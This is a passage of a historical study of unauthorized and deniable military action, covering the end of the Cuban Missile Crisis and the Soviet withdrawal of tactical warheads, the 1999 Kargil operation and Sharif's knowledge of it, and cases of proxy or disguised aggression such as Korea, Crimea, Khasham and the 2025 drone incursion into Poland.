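Khrushchev replied to Castro on 30 October, writing that "you proposed that we be the first to carry out a nuclear strike". He called this wrong because it would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first. He did not mention that Castro had proposed the strike only if Cuba was invaded, but he evidently knew. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, the same day that Castro wanted the missiles fired if the Americans attacked Cuba, and that "we were completely aghast". In his memoirs, Khrushchev again left out the condition and said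 that Castro had wanted a pre-emptive strike to save the missiles from destruction.

According to Alekseev (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Castro objected at once that he had meant a strike only if Cuba came under attack and Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. He suspected the translation, so Alekseev gave him the Russian text and his own drafts, and Castro could see that they matched. In his written answer to Khrushchev, quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, Castro conceded that he might have tried to say too much in too few lines, but repeated that nobody should leave an aggressor to decide when to use nuclear weapons.

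Thirty years later Alekseev blamed his own imperfect Spanish for Khrushchev's alarm. His cables from 1962 and the Russian text that Moscow received are better evidence. *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962), an English translation of that Russian text, says only that the moment would be right for "considering" the elimination of the danger, which is milder than the usual English version. The Russian text is also a little vaguer about the trigger, since one sentence refers to an "attack" where the usual version refers to an invasion, but the context makes the meaning clear enough.

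When the letters became public in 1990, newspapers drew opposite conclusions from them. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*, while the Deseret News ran *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990). Castro was right that he had asked for a nuclear strike only if the United States invaded Cuba. His best argument was that an invasion would also have been an attack on some 43,000 Soviet soldiers, so the superpowers would already have been at war. But he was describing a conventional invasion, and he wanted the Soviet Union to respond by using nuclear weapons first. Khrushchev summarized the request unfairly, but he had understood it.

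### Mikoyan in Havana

Khrushchev also told Castro that Castro's own telegram had amounted to consultation about withdrawing the missiles. Alekseev thought this probably offended Castro more than the accusation about a first strike. The Russian text of Khrushchev's letter referred to several alarming telegrams from Castro, who had sent only one, and Alekseev quietly changed the wording before delivering it.

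Khrushchev sent his deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan, to Havana in early November to repair the alliance. According to the National Security Archive (2012), Khrushchev wanted to remove the missiles smoothly and keep Cuba as an ally. He also wanted Castro to accept inspections, because Kennedy had made them a condition of his promise not to invade.

Mikoyan told the Cubans that an attack had seemed only hours away, and that coding and translating drafts for Castro's approval would have taken too long. Castro reasonably replied that Khrushchev could have told Kennedy he was ready to dismantle the missiles but had to discuss it with Cuba first. Mikoyan (1962) reported this reply to Moscow in *Ciphered Telegram from Anastas Mikoyan to CC CPSU*. Castro added that the basis of the settlement was already in Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy of 26 and 27 October. Khrushchev had made his first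 offer before Castro's telegram was finished, so the telegram cannot have been a consultation about that offer.

Castro suspected, correctly, that Moscow was still hiding part of its correspondence with Kennedy. Mikoyan assured him that he had seen everything, then checked and found one unimportant letter that had not reached Castro. Castro did not learn that the Americans were removing their missiles from Turkey as part of the deal until the spring of 1963, when Khrushchev accidentally read him a document that mentioned it.

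On 5 November Mikoyan suggested that UN observers could watch the missiles being loaded in a Cuban port without leaving their own ship. He expected the Cubans to agree. Castro refused all inspection, and added calmly that if his refusal put world peace at risk, he would consider the Soviet side "free of its obligations" and Cuba would resist alone. Nobody spoke for several minutes. Mikoyan attributed the remark to Castro's mood and sensitive character, and advised Moscow not to draw conclusions from it yet. The Americans later settled for looking at the missiles on Soviet ships at sea.

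### The plan to leave the warheads

Khrushchev had promised Kennedy to remove only the weapons that Americans called offensive, and Mikoyan told the Cubans that they would keep everything else. Neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy had mentioned the tactical warheads. Around 5 November the defence minister, Malinovsky, told General Pliyev that the tactical warheads would probably stay under his control.

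Three days later Mikoyan went further, proposing that Moscow train Cubans to operate "all Soviet weapons remaining in Cuba" and gradually send its own troops home instead of keeping a Soviet base. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko approved this on 9 November. On 13 November Mikoyan told Castro that the party leadership had decided to transfer Pliyev's weapons over time. He added that even inspectors on the ground would be practically unable to find the warheads.

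The National Security Archive interprets this as a plan to make Cuba a nuclear power. That is a natural reading of "all", and Mikoyan mentioned the warheads in the same conversation, which supports it. But none of the published promises to Cuba expressly includes nuclear warheads, and Malinovsky had just assigned the warheads to Pliyev. Soviet leaders may have agreed to hand over the launchers without deciding who would hold the warheads.

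### The order to fire and the message to the UN

Just after Mikoyan had promised no more concessions, Khrushchev accepted an American demand to withdraw the Il-28 bombers. Castro refused to see Mikoyan for two days. According to the National Security Archive (2012), he also ordered his forces to shoot at low-flying American reconnaissance planes, ending the ceasefire he had granted for the negotiations.

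On 15 November Castro warned U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, in a letter that Cuba would fire on American reconnaissance planes (Realtime1960s, *Castro Issues Warning on Reconnaissance Flights*). American readiness to invade Cuba peaked the same day, according to *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007). Castro had the right to defend Cuban airspace, but if his gunners had killed a pilot, the Americans might have attacked an island where Soviet troops still had nuclear weapons. The low-level flights stopped about a week later.

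Castro also sent instructions to Carlos Lechuga, Cuba's representative at the UN, saying that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep". The National Security Archive dates the message to 20 November and thinks Castro wanted to use the weapons as leverage in negotiations. The Miami Herald dates it to 19 November and says that Castro ordered Lechuga to announce that the warheads were in Cuba, then quickly withdrew the order.

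Castro had a reasonable motive for such behaviour, though Soviet officials tended to attribute it to his temperament. Secret weapons could not deter an American invasion, and in August he had urged Khrushchev to make the missile deployment public. But Khrushchev had just obtained a promise that the Americans would not invade, and news of the warheads could have led them to withdraw it.

### The conversation of 22 November

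On the night of 21–22 November, Mikoyan asked Moscow for permission to tell Castro that the tactical weapons would be withdrawn. He suggested explaining that an "unpublished law" prohibited transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. The Presidium approved both proposals the next morning.

That evening Mikoyan talked with the Cuban leaders for about four hours. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of A I Mikoyan’s Conversation with Comrades F Castro* (1962) gives the Soviet record. Castro, who was in a bad mood because Kennedy had said all nuclear weapons had left Cuba, asked whether this was true of the tactical ones. Mikoyan said the tactical weapons were still in Cuba, in Pliyev's hands, that Moscow had promised nothing about them, and that the Americans did not know they existed. He then said that Soviet law prohibited giving nuclear weapons to anybody.

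Castro asked whether the weapons could stay in Cuba under Soviet control. A law against transferring them would have allowed this, so Mikoyan needed another reason to refuse. He said that without a Soviet base, the remaining Soviet officers would only be advisers to the Cuban army. He insisted that Moscow was removing the weapons "of our own will" and not because of American demands. Castro later asked when the Soviets were going to repeal the law. "We will see," Mikoyan answered. "It is our right to do so."

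The law Mikoyan cited almost certainly did not exist. He had proposed it to his colleagues as something to tell the Cubans, and neither he nor Gromyko seems to have raised any legal obstacle two weeks earlier, when they agreed to transfer all the remaining weapons. Citing the law let Mikoyan refuse without telling Castro that Moscow did not trust him, and it implied that every other ally faced the same rule. His claim that the Soviet Union had never given nuclear weapons to anyone was more truthful, and Moscow kept to that policy with its European allies.

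### Why Moscow took the weapons away

Castro's actions in November explain the decision better than his October letter alone. Khrushchev had already read the letter, and been appalled by it, when his government approved the transfer plan on 9 November. Over the next twelve days, Castro threatened to shoot down American planes, against Moscow's wishes, and then tried to bring the warheads into negotiations at the UN. The letter must have looked more worrying after that, since an invasion was the situation in which Cubans would have used tactical nuclear weapons.

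Moscow's fear that Washington would find out about the warheads is hard to separate from its distrust of Castro, because Washington would most likely have learned of them from the Cubans. Mikoyan also told Castro that the Americans had feared a transfer of missiles to Cuban control more than their deployment on the island. If Kennedy had discovered that Moscow was training Cubans to use nuclear weapons, he could hardly have kept his promise not to invade.

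The general Soviet reluctance to share control was probably a weaker motive. It did not prevent the plan of 9 November, unless Moscow never meant that plan to include the warheads. But it may help explain why the Presidium accepted Mikoyan's reversal overnight. The National Security Archive argues that the Cubans would have kept the weapons if they had been more compliant. This is possible, but Khrushchev had already given up the bombers under American pressure and might well have given up the warheads too.

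A telegram from Malinovsky dated 20 November orders Pliyev to load the tactical warheads on the steamship *Atkarsk*. If the date is correct, the Defence Ministry was preparing to remove the weapons before Mikoyan proposed it, and he deserves less of the credit. However, the warheads left on a different ship, and the telegram may have been a draft or its date may be a copying error.

### A withdrawal that Washington did not notice

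Soviet troops began moving the warheads to the port of Mariel on 25 November. Mikoyan met Kennedy four days later, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between J. Kennedy and A. I. Mikoyan* (1962). The loading was still going on. The *Arkhangelsk* sailed with all 98 warheads at nine in the morning on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying.

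Moscow could remove the warheads without Castro's consent because Pliyev's men still had custody of them. Castro could complain, but he had no way to use or keep them. If the Cubans had already taken them over, Mikoyan would have had to persuade Castro to give them back.

Secrecy also made the withdrawal easier. Raymond Garthoff thought that if Washington had known about the roughly one hundred tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, doubts about whether all of them had left would have seriously disrupted the settlement. Proving that none remained would have been very difficult, especially because Castro refused inspections.

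Coleman shows that American officials treated nuclear warheads for the Luna launchers as a possible risk, even without conclusive evidence. On 17 November the CIA director, John McCone, warned Kennedy about the short-range missiles still on the island. Moscow never told Washington that it had removed the warheads, so officials were still worried after the warheads were gone. In January 1963 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told senators that the Cuban crisis was "in no sense over".

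## Kargil 1999: the Pakistani army's operation and what the prime minister knew

In the winter and spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought for two months to drive them off, less than a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, says his army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, started the operation without telling him. Musharraf said he had briefed Sharif several times. Sharif ordered the troops home in July, and in October the army overthrew him.

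### The empty posts above Kargil

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947. The Line of Control marks roughly where their armies stood at the end of the 1971 war, and both countries promised to respect it in the 1972 Simla Agreement. Near the Indian town of Kargil, the line crosses mountains so inhospitable that both armies used to leave many posts in autumn and return in spring. A former Indian diplomat recalls in Open's *Kargil and Clinton* that each side had respected this custom for years.

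The empty posts overlooked a road that supplied Indian troops in Ladakh and on the Siachen glacier, which India had seized in 1984. The Foreign Policy Association's *Pakistan the Kargil debate resurfaces* estimates that at least 1,500 to 2,000 Pakistani mountain infantry crossed the line, and that by May they held more than 300 square miles. They came mainly from the Northern Light Infantry, a force under the army's command. Pakistan claimed they were mujahideen, irregular fighters who had joined the Kashmiri revolt against India.

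In *The making of the Kargil disaster* (2018), an extract from her book on the war, the journalist Nasim Zehra attributes the plan to a "Kargil clique" of four officers. They were Musharraf, army chief since October 1998; his chief of general staff, Aziz Khan; Mahmud Ahmed, the corps commander for the area; and Javed Hassan, who led the troops in Pakistan's Northern Areas. They kept the plan from the heads of the navy and air force. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the army's director of military operations talked of broadcasting recorded messages in Pashto, a language spoken along the Afghan border, for Indian listeners to intercept.

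On 21 February 1999 Sharif and India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, signed a declaration in Lahore that was meant to begin a peace process. Hindustan Times (2024) reports that Musharraf had already approved the crossing. A diary found on a dead Pakistani captain records that Musharraf visited the troops near the line in March. In January the generals could perhaps have said that they knew of no policy against the operation, but they continued it after the Lahore declaration, when they could no longer say so.

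### What Sharif heard from January to May

Musharraf gave his version in his 2006 memoir, which Rediff summarizes. Zehra interviewed many of the people involved, and a review of her book in the Pakistani magazine Herald describes her findings on the early meetings.

| Briefing | Musharraf's version | Zehra's version |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January, Skardu | The army explained a "defensive manoeuvre" | The generals said troops had to become more active along the line, but not that they had already crossed it |
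| 5 February, Kel | The same explanation | Nothing specific about the operation |
| 12 or 13 March, intelligence headquarters | A comprehensive review | Sharif agreed to "upgrade the freedom movement in Kashmir"; nothing specific about the operation |
| 17 May, Ojhri Camp | A further briefing | The first detailed account |

Even if Musharraf's list is accurate, it does not show that Sharif approved an invasion. A prime minister told of a defensive manoeuvre has little reason to think his soldiers are occupying Indian posts. Shahid Aziz, who headed the analysis wing of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, has also denied that the operation was defensive, saying nothing indicated that India was about to attack. Musharraf weakened his own case in an interview quoted in IANS's *Pak Army chief admits military's direct role in Kargil misadventure*. He said that the local command had decided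 to man a vacant stretch of the line and that "there is no need to get approval or permission from anyone".

By 17 May the Indian press was reporting the infiltration, and the generals needed political support. They briefed Sharif on a five-phase plan in which fighting around Kargil would draw Indian troops out of the Kashmir valley and guerrillas would then cut the valley off. They promised that the posts were impregnable, that India would not fight seriously for them, that no foreign pressure would follow and that the operation would need no extra money. Aziz Khan told Sharif that he could go down in history as the man who won Kashmir. The generals' maps used symbols without text and did not clearly mark the Line of Control, and nobody said that Pakistani troops had crossed it.

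Sartaj Aziz, the foreign minister, asked whether the plan broke the promises made at Lahore. Sharif answered that Pakistan would never get Kashmir "through paperwork". That evening the defence secretary, Iftikhar Ali Khan, a retired general, followed Sharif to the lift at his residence and told him what the symbols meant. Sharif asked, "Why a war? And who has crossed the LoC?"

Sharif summoned Musharraf the next day. In Zehra's account, Musharraf admitted crossing the line, and when Sharif asked on whose authority, he replied, "On my own responsibility". Musharraf offered to withdraw the troops if Sharif gave the order. Sharif told Iftikhar that since the army was part of the government, "from today onwards we will support the army". Only these three were present, and Iftikhar opposed the operation, so the exact words may not be reliable. But the exchange does not flatter Sharif, and his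 government did publicly defend the army from then on.

Most of the other insiders said Sharif learned of the operation late. *‘Musharraf never briefed PM on Kargil operation’* (Butt, 2015) reports that Majeed Malik, Sharif's minister for Kashmir, wrote that Musharraf did not brief Sharif beforehand. Jamshed Gulzar Kiani, an ISI general, said in 2008 that Sharif was told only after the troops had moved, and not in full, and that Sharif then approved the operation provided it would succeed (reported by Rediff). Dawn's *Nawaz briefed on Kargil before launch of operation* cites the memoirs of another minister, Gohar Ayub Khan, for the opposing claim that Sharif was briefed before the launch. Khan had praised the army in cabinet at the time, and the briefing could have been one of the vague briefings.

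Shamshad Ahmad, then foreign secretary, defends Sharif more strongly. In Kashmir Times' *Trump’s Boast Rekindles Kargil’s Buried Secret*, he recalls that Sharif looked "visibly shocked" on 17 May. But Zehra describes a relaxed prime minister who joked about raising Pakistan's flag in Srinagar, Indian Kashmir's largest city. Her version better explains why Iftikhar had to chase him to the lift.

The crossing was therefore almost certainly unauthorized, and insubordinate at least from the Lahore summit onwards. Sharif adopted the operation on 18 May, just after the man responsible had offered to reverse it. Zehra thinks the prospect of winning Kashmir tempted Sharif. Later that month three of his ministers worried that a sudden withdrawal would cost many lives. They also feared that if the operation failed, the government might be blamed and the army might take power.

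### Admissions since the war

Sharif has never conceded that he knew of the plan in advance. In May 2024 he told his party that Pakistan had violated the agreement with Vajpayee and that "it was our fault" (The Wire's *'Objective View'* (2024)). He had said in 2016 that Vajpayee was right to feel stabbed in the back. In both speeches he admitted a breach by Pakistan but did not say how far he was personally responsible.

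In September 2024 the army chief, General Asim Munir, named Kargil among the wars in which Pakistani soldiers had died. IANS called this the first such acknowledgement by a serving chief, though the army had in effect acknowledged it in 2010, when it listed hundreds of its dead on its website. In July 2026 the president and the prime minister, Sharif's brother Shehbaz, publicly honoured Captain Karnal Sher Khan as a hero of the war, according to The Express Tribune's *President, PM hail Kargil martyr* (2026). Two weeks later the opposition politician Fazal-ur-Rehman accused the army of having concealed its casualties and said that Pakistan had taken back the captain's body only because India insisted, according to Hindustan Times' *Pakistan politician reminds Islamabad how its army refused dead bodies of soldiers* (2026). Pakistan now openly acknowledges that the men were soldiers, but it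 has published no official inquiry into who sent them.

### How India identified the soldiers

In early May, hidden attackers ambushed Indian patrols about five miles inside Indian-held territory. Lavoy (2010) recounts in the *Introduction* to a study of the war that Indian officials took the attackers for Kashmiri militants. It took them several weeks to realize that the attackers were trained infantry and much more numerous than they had thought.

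The clearest evidence came from telephone calls in which Musharraf, then in Beijing, discussed the operation with Aziz Khan. India's external intelligence agency recorded their calls of 26 and 29 May. In one of them, according to NewsX's *Kargil Tape*, Aziz described a meeting at which the air and naval chiefs had complained to Sharif that Musharraf had not told them about the operation.

India first used the recordings privately. NewsMobile reports that an envoy named Mishra flew to Islamabad on 3 or 4 June with a foreign ministry official, Vivek Katju. The next morning Mishra went alone to hand over a tape and a transcript, and indicated that India had more. On 11 June, the day before Sartaj Aziz was due in Delhi, India released the recordings to the press. Releasing them alerted Pakistan's generals that their telephones were insecure, but it also discredited the claim that Pakistan had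 no soldiers in the fighting.

The taped calls are too weak as evidence to refute Musharraf's claim that Sharif knew all along, although SDPI's *Kargil Redux* argues that they do. The calls took place more than a week after the Ojhri Camp briefing, so they show Sharif dealing with an operation he had already heard about and do not show what anyone told him in January.

### Whether Delhi thought Sharif was deceived

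Indian leaders did not settle on one view of Sharif's role. The diplomat writing in Open remembers that India felt "betrayed and humiliated by Sharif". But in late May the defence minister, George Fernandes, publicly suggested that the army had planned the intrusion and that Sharif's government had played little part, and he was fiercely criticised for it. Quietly taking the tape to Islamabad also made most sense if Sharif might be willing to act against his generals, or at least be embarrassed by them.

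What Sharif knew mattered more to India's diplomacy than to its military orders. The intruders threatened the road whether or not he had sent them, and by late May he was defending the operation. India put its whole military on alert, moved armoured forces to the international border and used its air force in combat for the first time since 1971. It lost two fighters and a helicopter in the first three days of air attacks. Yet it kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, which forced the infantry to attack uphill against prepared positions. Nearly 500 Indian soldiers died. Estimates of Pakistani deaths range from 400 to 700.

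India had good reasons for this restraint whether or not Sharif was innocent. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and wherever Indian diplomats went, American officials warned them not to cross the Line of Control. Staying behind the line also let India demand that others defend it. The conflict remained dangerous despite this restraint. On 24 June, Indian pilots may have come within moments of bombing a place where, unknown to them, Sharif and Musharraf were visiting troops.

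### American pressure on Pakistan

The Pakistani army helped to expose its own story as false. In late May its intelligence directorate briefed Western military attachés, who came away believing that Pakistani soldiers were fighting across the Line of Control. The State Department then called on Pakistan to withdraw them. When a Pakistani official asked the American ambassador, William Milam, for the source of this accusation, Milam named the Pakistani army. Zehra quotes Milam's recollection that the official's "face fell".

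President Bill Clinton wrote to both prime ministers in early June and made a Pakistani withdrawal the condition for any American help with a settlement. *Back from nuclear brink* (2004), by his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, describes the pressure that followed. Washington announced that most of the intruders belonged to the Pakistani army, and let it be known that it would hold up a $100 million loan from the International Monetary Fund. Sharif telephoned on 3 July to say he was coming to Washington, and he came even though Clinton told him not to unless he was ready to announce an unconditional withdrawal. Clinton had told him, "Your army is in the wrong here," according to the historian Taylor Branch, whose interviews with Clinton are quoted in Rediff (2013).

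### The meeting of 4 July

Clinton's advisers prepared two press statements. One praised Sharif as a peacemaker for restoring the Line of Control, and the other blamed him for the crisis. They wanted a withdrawal that Sharif could survive. Talbott writes that they looked for "just enough cover" for him to go home and give the army its orders.

The two leaders met at Blair House. Clinton refused to mediate over Kashmir without India's consent, then asked whether Sharif knew how far his military had gone in preparing nuclear-armed missiles. Sharif seemed surprised. He later denied giving any order about nuclear weapons and said he feared for his life. Clinton threatened to release the hostile statement, and after a break Sharif accepted the friendly one. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan on the Situation* (1999), published by the American Presidency Project, records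 their agreement on "concrete steps" to restore the line. Clinton also promised to take a personal interest in talks between India and Pakistan once the troops had gone.

Talbott takes Sharif's surprise as evidence that the prime minister did not know everything his commanders were doing and did not fully control them. But Sharif would have been just as surprised if the American reports were wrong. Talbott was not in the room. He learned of the exchange from Clinton and from Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who was present. Riedel has stood by the "disturbing reports" in a prologue to *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2009). The US government has not published the intelligence behind them. Musharraf denies the story in his memoir and says that Pakistan could not yet deliver a nuclear weapon in 1999.

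American officials may have seen real missile movements but misjudged their purpose, since an army that feared an Indian attack might disperse its missiles to protect them. Clinton afterwards thought the world had been closer to nuclear war than in 1962. Lavoy, in his introduction to the volume that includes Riedel's chapter, judges that the conflict did not come close to nuclear war. The unpublished reports are not enough to support Clinton's comparison. But if they were accurate, Pakistan's generals had twice in one year taken steps towards war without telling the prime minister.

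### Getting the army to leave

Sharif had no separate force to compel his army to withdraw, but he did not need one. Indian troops were retaking the heights before he flew to Washington, and the men still holding out were short of supplies. The army had denied that they were soldiers, so it could hardly rescue them openly. Musharraf could either lose the remaining posts one by one or obey an order that let him blame the politicians, and he obeyed. On 11 July senior officers from the two armies agreed on a timetable for the withdrawal, and India halted its air attacks while the Pakistanis left. Fighting over some peaks continued until about 26 July.

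The withdrawal was credible evidence of what Sharif wanted, because he gave up ground that his generals still called a victory, but it was poor evidence that he could prevent another such operation. None of the planners lost his post over Kargil, and in September Sharif confirmed Musharraf in a second post, as chairman of the committee of service chiefs. In mid-July, India's supporters paid for advertisements in American and British newspapers that called the Pakistani army a "rogue" force. The advertisements seem to have changed no minds in Washington, but they infuriated Pakistani officers when Sharif most needed their cooperation.

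### The coup

Musharraf claimed afterwards that Sharif had thrown away a military success. The Foreign Policy Association compares this to the German myth that civilians had stabbed an undefeated army in the back in 1918. Sharif let it be known that the army had acted without his knowledge. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that Kargil created the biggest rift between them, according to Bhat's article on the book.

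On 12 October, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka, Sharif dismissed him and named the head of the ISI, Ziauddin Butt, in his place. The authorities refused Musharraf's airliner permission to land at Karachi. Aziz Khan and Mahmud Ahmed, who had helped plan Kargil, sent troops to seize the government, and by that night Musharraf was in power. A court sentenced Sharif to life imprisonment for hijacking the plane, and at the end of 2000 he went into exile in Saudi Arabia.

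Kargil was not the only cause of the coup. Sharif had forced out the previous army chief a year earlier, and his attempt to remove the new one was clumsy. But he had reason to fear the generals in July, and they overthrew him when he finally tried to punish their leader. A government in this position can sincerely want to end an unauthorized operation and still put off punishing anyone for it. Rivals who treat the delay as proof of complicity may be wrong, and if they demand a public purge as well as a withdrawal, they may get neither.

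Clinton handled this better than most outsiders in earlier crises. He used the loan and the hostile statement to make staying in Kargil worse for Sharif than leaving, then gave him a document he could defend at home. Stimson, by contrast, had offered Japan's moderates sympathy in 1931 without a comparable threat. The document gave Sharif enough political cover to withdraw the troops, but it could not protect him afterward. In July 2001, Vajpayee hosted Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, for peace talks at Agra.

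## Deniable aggression: volunteers, proxies and claimed local initiative

Because officers sometimes do attack without orders, a government that ordered an attack can pretend that it didn't. Rivals remember cases like Mukden and cannot immediately dismiss the denial. The government can exploit this doubt by claiming that the attackers were private citizens, as Pakistan did at Kargil, or that its own forces made a mistake.

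### How much a denial should count

A rival may learn little from a denial, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the rival initially sees a 50 percent chance that the other government ordered an attack, and that governments deny 95 percent of unauthorized attacks and 80 percent of the attacks they ordered. Among 100 attacks of each kind, the rival would hear 95 true denials and 80 false ones, so the chance that a denied attack was unauthorized is 95 in 175, or about 54 percent.

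Suppose that unauthorized and ordered attacks are equally common, and that governments punish the commander and withdraw after 60 percent of unauthorized attacks but only 5 percent of ordered ones. For every 100 attacks of each kind, both steps would follow 60 unauthorized attacks and 5 ordered ones, so a rival who sees both steps can be about 92 percent sure that the attack was unauthorized.

| What the government does | After unauthorized attacks | After ordered attacks | Chance that the attack was unauthorized |
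|---|---|---|---|
| Denies ordering it | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Punishes the commander and withdraws | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Fails to do both | 40% | 95% | 30% |

The ratio between the two percentages in each row shows how strong the evidence is. Guilty governments deny attacks almost as often as innocent ones do, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. A withdrawal is much stronger evidence, because guilty governments seldom give up what they attacked to get. The 5 percent may be too low for an attack that has already failed, because a government that ordered it loses little by withdrawing and may be glad to blame a general who only followed orders.

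Whether a rival believes a denial also depends on how common it thinks unauthorized attacks are. If it thought that only one attack in a hundred was unauthorized, then even after a denial it would put the chance that this attack was unauthorized at about 1 percent. False denials are therefore useful only because some attacks really are unauthorized.

The last row may provide almost no evidence when a government fears its own army. Such a government might manage to punish those responsible and withdraw after only 10 percent of unauthorized attacks. Its failure to do so would then lower the chance that the attack was unauthorized only from 50 to 49 percent. Sharif, who left the Kargil planners in their posts, was in roughly this position.

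Denials are weak evidence, but governments still issue them and rivals often let them stand, partly because a rival can have good reasons to accept a story it does not believe.

### Chinese volunteers and Soviet pilots

China's army entered Korea in October 1950 as the Chinese People's Volunteers. According to Hershberg's *Russian Documents on the Korean War, 1950-53*, China's leaders secretly put Peng Dehuai, one of the country's most senior generals, in command on 8 October. His men crossed the Yalu in regular divisions. In November the Chinese government said that its people were volunteering to help Korea and that it saw no reason to stop them. It compared them to Lafayette, the French nobleman who fought in the American Revolution.

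American commanders knew that the "volunteers" were regular Chinese troops, because they had prisoners from identifiable Chinese units. MacArthur reported the Chinese presence to the UN in early November 1950, and in February 1951 the General Assembly found that China itself had engaged in aggression. But the United States did not declare war on China or bomb Manchuria. Peng signed the 1953 armistice as commander of the volunteers, and the Americans signed the same document, although they had rejected that fiction for nearly three years.

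Stalin was anxious to hide the Soviet role in the Korean War, and Washington helped him do it. In July 1950 he told his ambassador in Pyongyang that Soviet advisers could visit the front in civilian clothes, posing as Pravda reporters, and that the ambassador would be held personally responsible if any were captured. Soviet pilots later fought Americans over North Korea for about two years. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) cites American intelligence reports that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The agencies called this a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The American government kept the reports secret for decades.

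### Crimea, 2014

On 27 February 2014 armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the parliament of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula where Russia had a naval base, and others surrounded Ukrainian garrisons. On 4 March President Vladimir Putin told reporters that these were local self-defence units, and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. Russia annexed Crimea two weeks later. In April Putin admitted that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defence units, and in 2015 he described giving the order to start the operation.

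The Ukrainian government said from the start that the men were Russian soldiers, and on 28 February President Barack Obama spoke publicly of Russian military movements. Western governments imposed sanctions and shut Russia out of the G8, but they sent no troops. Ukraine's acting leaders did not order a counter-attack either. Their defence minister told them he could muster only about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers, and they feared a full invasion.

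The disguise therefore probably mattered less than Russia's military superiority, though it did add some confusion when that was most useful. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, observe that Western news organizations respectfully reported Moscow's flat denials about Ukraine despite ample evidence against them. By the time Putin dropped the story, he had a fait accompli. Russia then issued a medal for the return of Crimea, which a government would not do if it wanted to show that its soldiers had acted without permission.

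### Khasham, 2018

On 7 February 2018 about 500 pro-government fighters attacked an outpost near Khasham, in eastern Syria, where American special forces were working with a Kurdish-led militia. Many of the attackers belonged to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. They had crossed the Euphrates from the Russian zone of operations into the American one.

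American and Russian officers had a telephone line for avoiding clashes. *The Puzzle of Russian Behavior in Deir al-Zour* (Marten, 2018) reports that the Americans used it before, during and after the fighting, and that the Russians assured them no Russians were involved. American aircraft then bombed the attackers. The battle lasted four hours and killed no Americans. According to Pentagon documents, it killed 200 to 300 of the attackers.

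The Russian denial made the American response easier. The defense secretary, Jim Mattis, later told senators that the Russian command had said "it was not their people" and that he had ordered the force "to be annihilated" (Tharoor, 2023, *The battle in Syria that looms behind Wagner's rebellion*). If the Russian officers had claimed the men, Mattis would have had to consider whether killing them might start a war with Russia. By disowning them, Moscow avoided blame for the attack but gave up the protection that Russian soldiers would have had.

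The day after the battle, Mattis called the attack "perplexing" and said nobody could expect Russia to restrain forces it did not control, according to the Department of Defense transcript *Media Availability with Secretary Mattis*. Nine days later he was more sceptical, doubting that 257 people had all suddenly decided by themselves to cross the river and start shelling, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Vows Probe Into Syria Attack Involving Russians*.

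By late March a similar group had moved too close to American positions and fallen back after the American and Russian military chiefs talked. Mattis said in the Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Mattis at the Pentagon* that he believed Russia controlled such forces, but he still thought the Russian officers on the telephone in February had been honest. He could be right about both, because those officers may not have known what Prigozhin had arranged in Moscow.

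Meduza's *U.S. intelligence links troll factory founder Evgeny Prigozhin to top Syrian and Kremlin officials* (2018) summarizes a Washington Post report on intercepted communications in which Prigozhin told a senior Syrian official that an unnamed Russian minister had given him permission for a "fast and strong" initiative. Prigozhin was also in touch with Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino, before and after the attack.

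Marten weighs several explanations for the attack. Prigozhin may have acted alone out of greed, since one of his companies had a contract for a quarter of the oil and gas from any Syrian fields it captured. The Kremlin may have approved the attack to test whether the Americans would defend their allies. Putin had said in 2012 that private military companies could serve national interests "without the direct participation of the government". Russian generals who resented Prigozhin may also have known what would happen to his men and let them go ahead, though Marten concedes there is no public evidence for this.

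In June 2023, Prigozhin said that Wagner had been the advance force of an operation against the Islamic State, and that the Russian air support it expected never came. He blamed the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, but he was feuding with both at the time and had a reason to make them look treacherous. The intercepts are better evidence, although Prigozhin may have exaggerated his backing in them to impress the Syrians. They make a purely private venture unlikely, but permission from one minister does not show that Putin ordered an attack on Americans.

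The Russian government changed its account slowly. The foreign ministry said that five Russian citizens might have died, and later acknowledged several dozen wounded. Russian doctors and relatives of the fighters put the death toll at 80 or more.

### Drones over Poland, 2025

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian air attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch jets shot down several of them. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland and offered to discuss the matter with Warsaw. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had sent the drones off course.

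This claim of accident had some support. Many of the drones were unarmed decoys, Russia and Ukraine both jam satellite navigation, and single drones had strayed into Poland before. But so many had never entered at once, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, pointed out that for the first time a large share had flown in directly from Belarus instead of over Ukraine. When President Donald Trump said that it could have been a mistake, Tusk replied that it was not.

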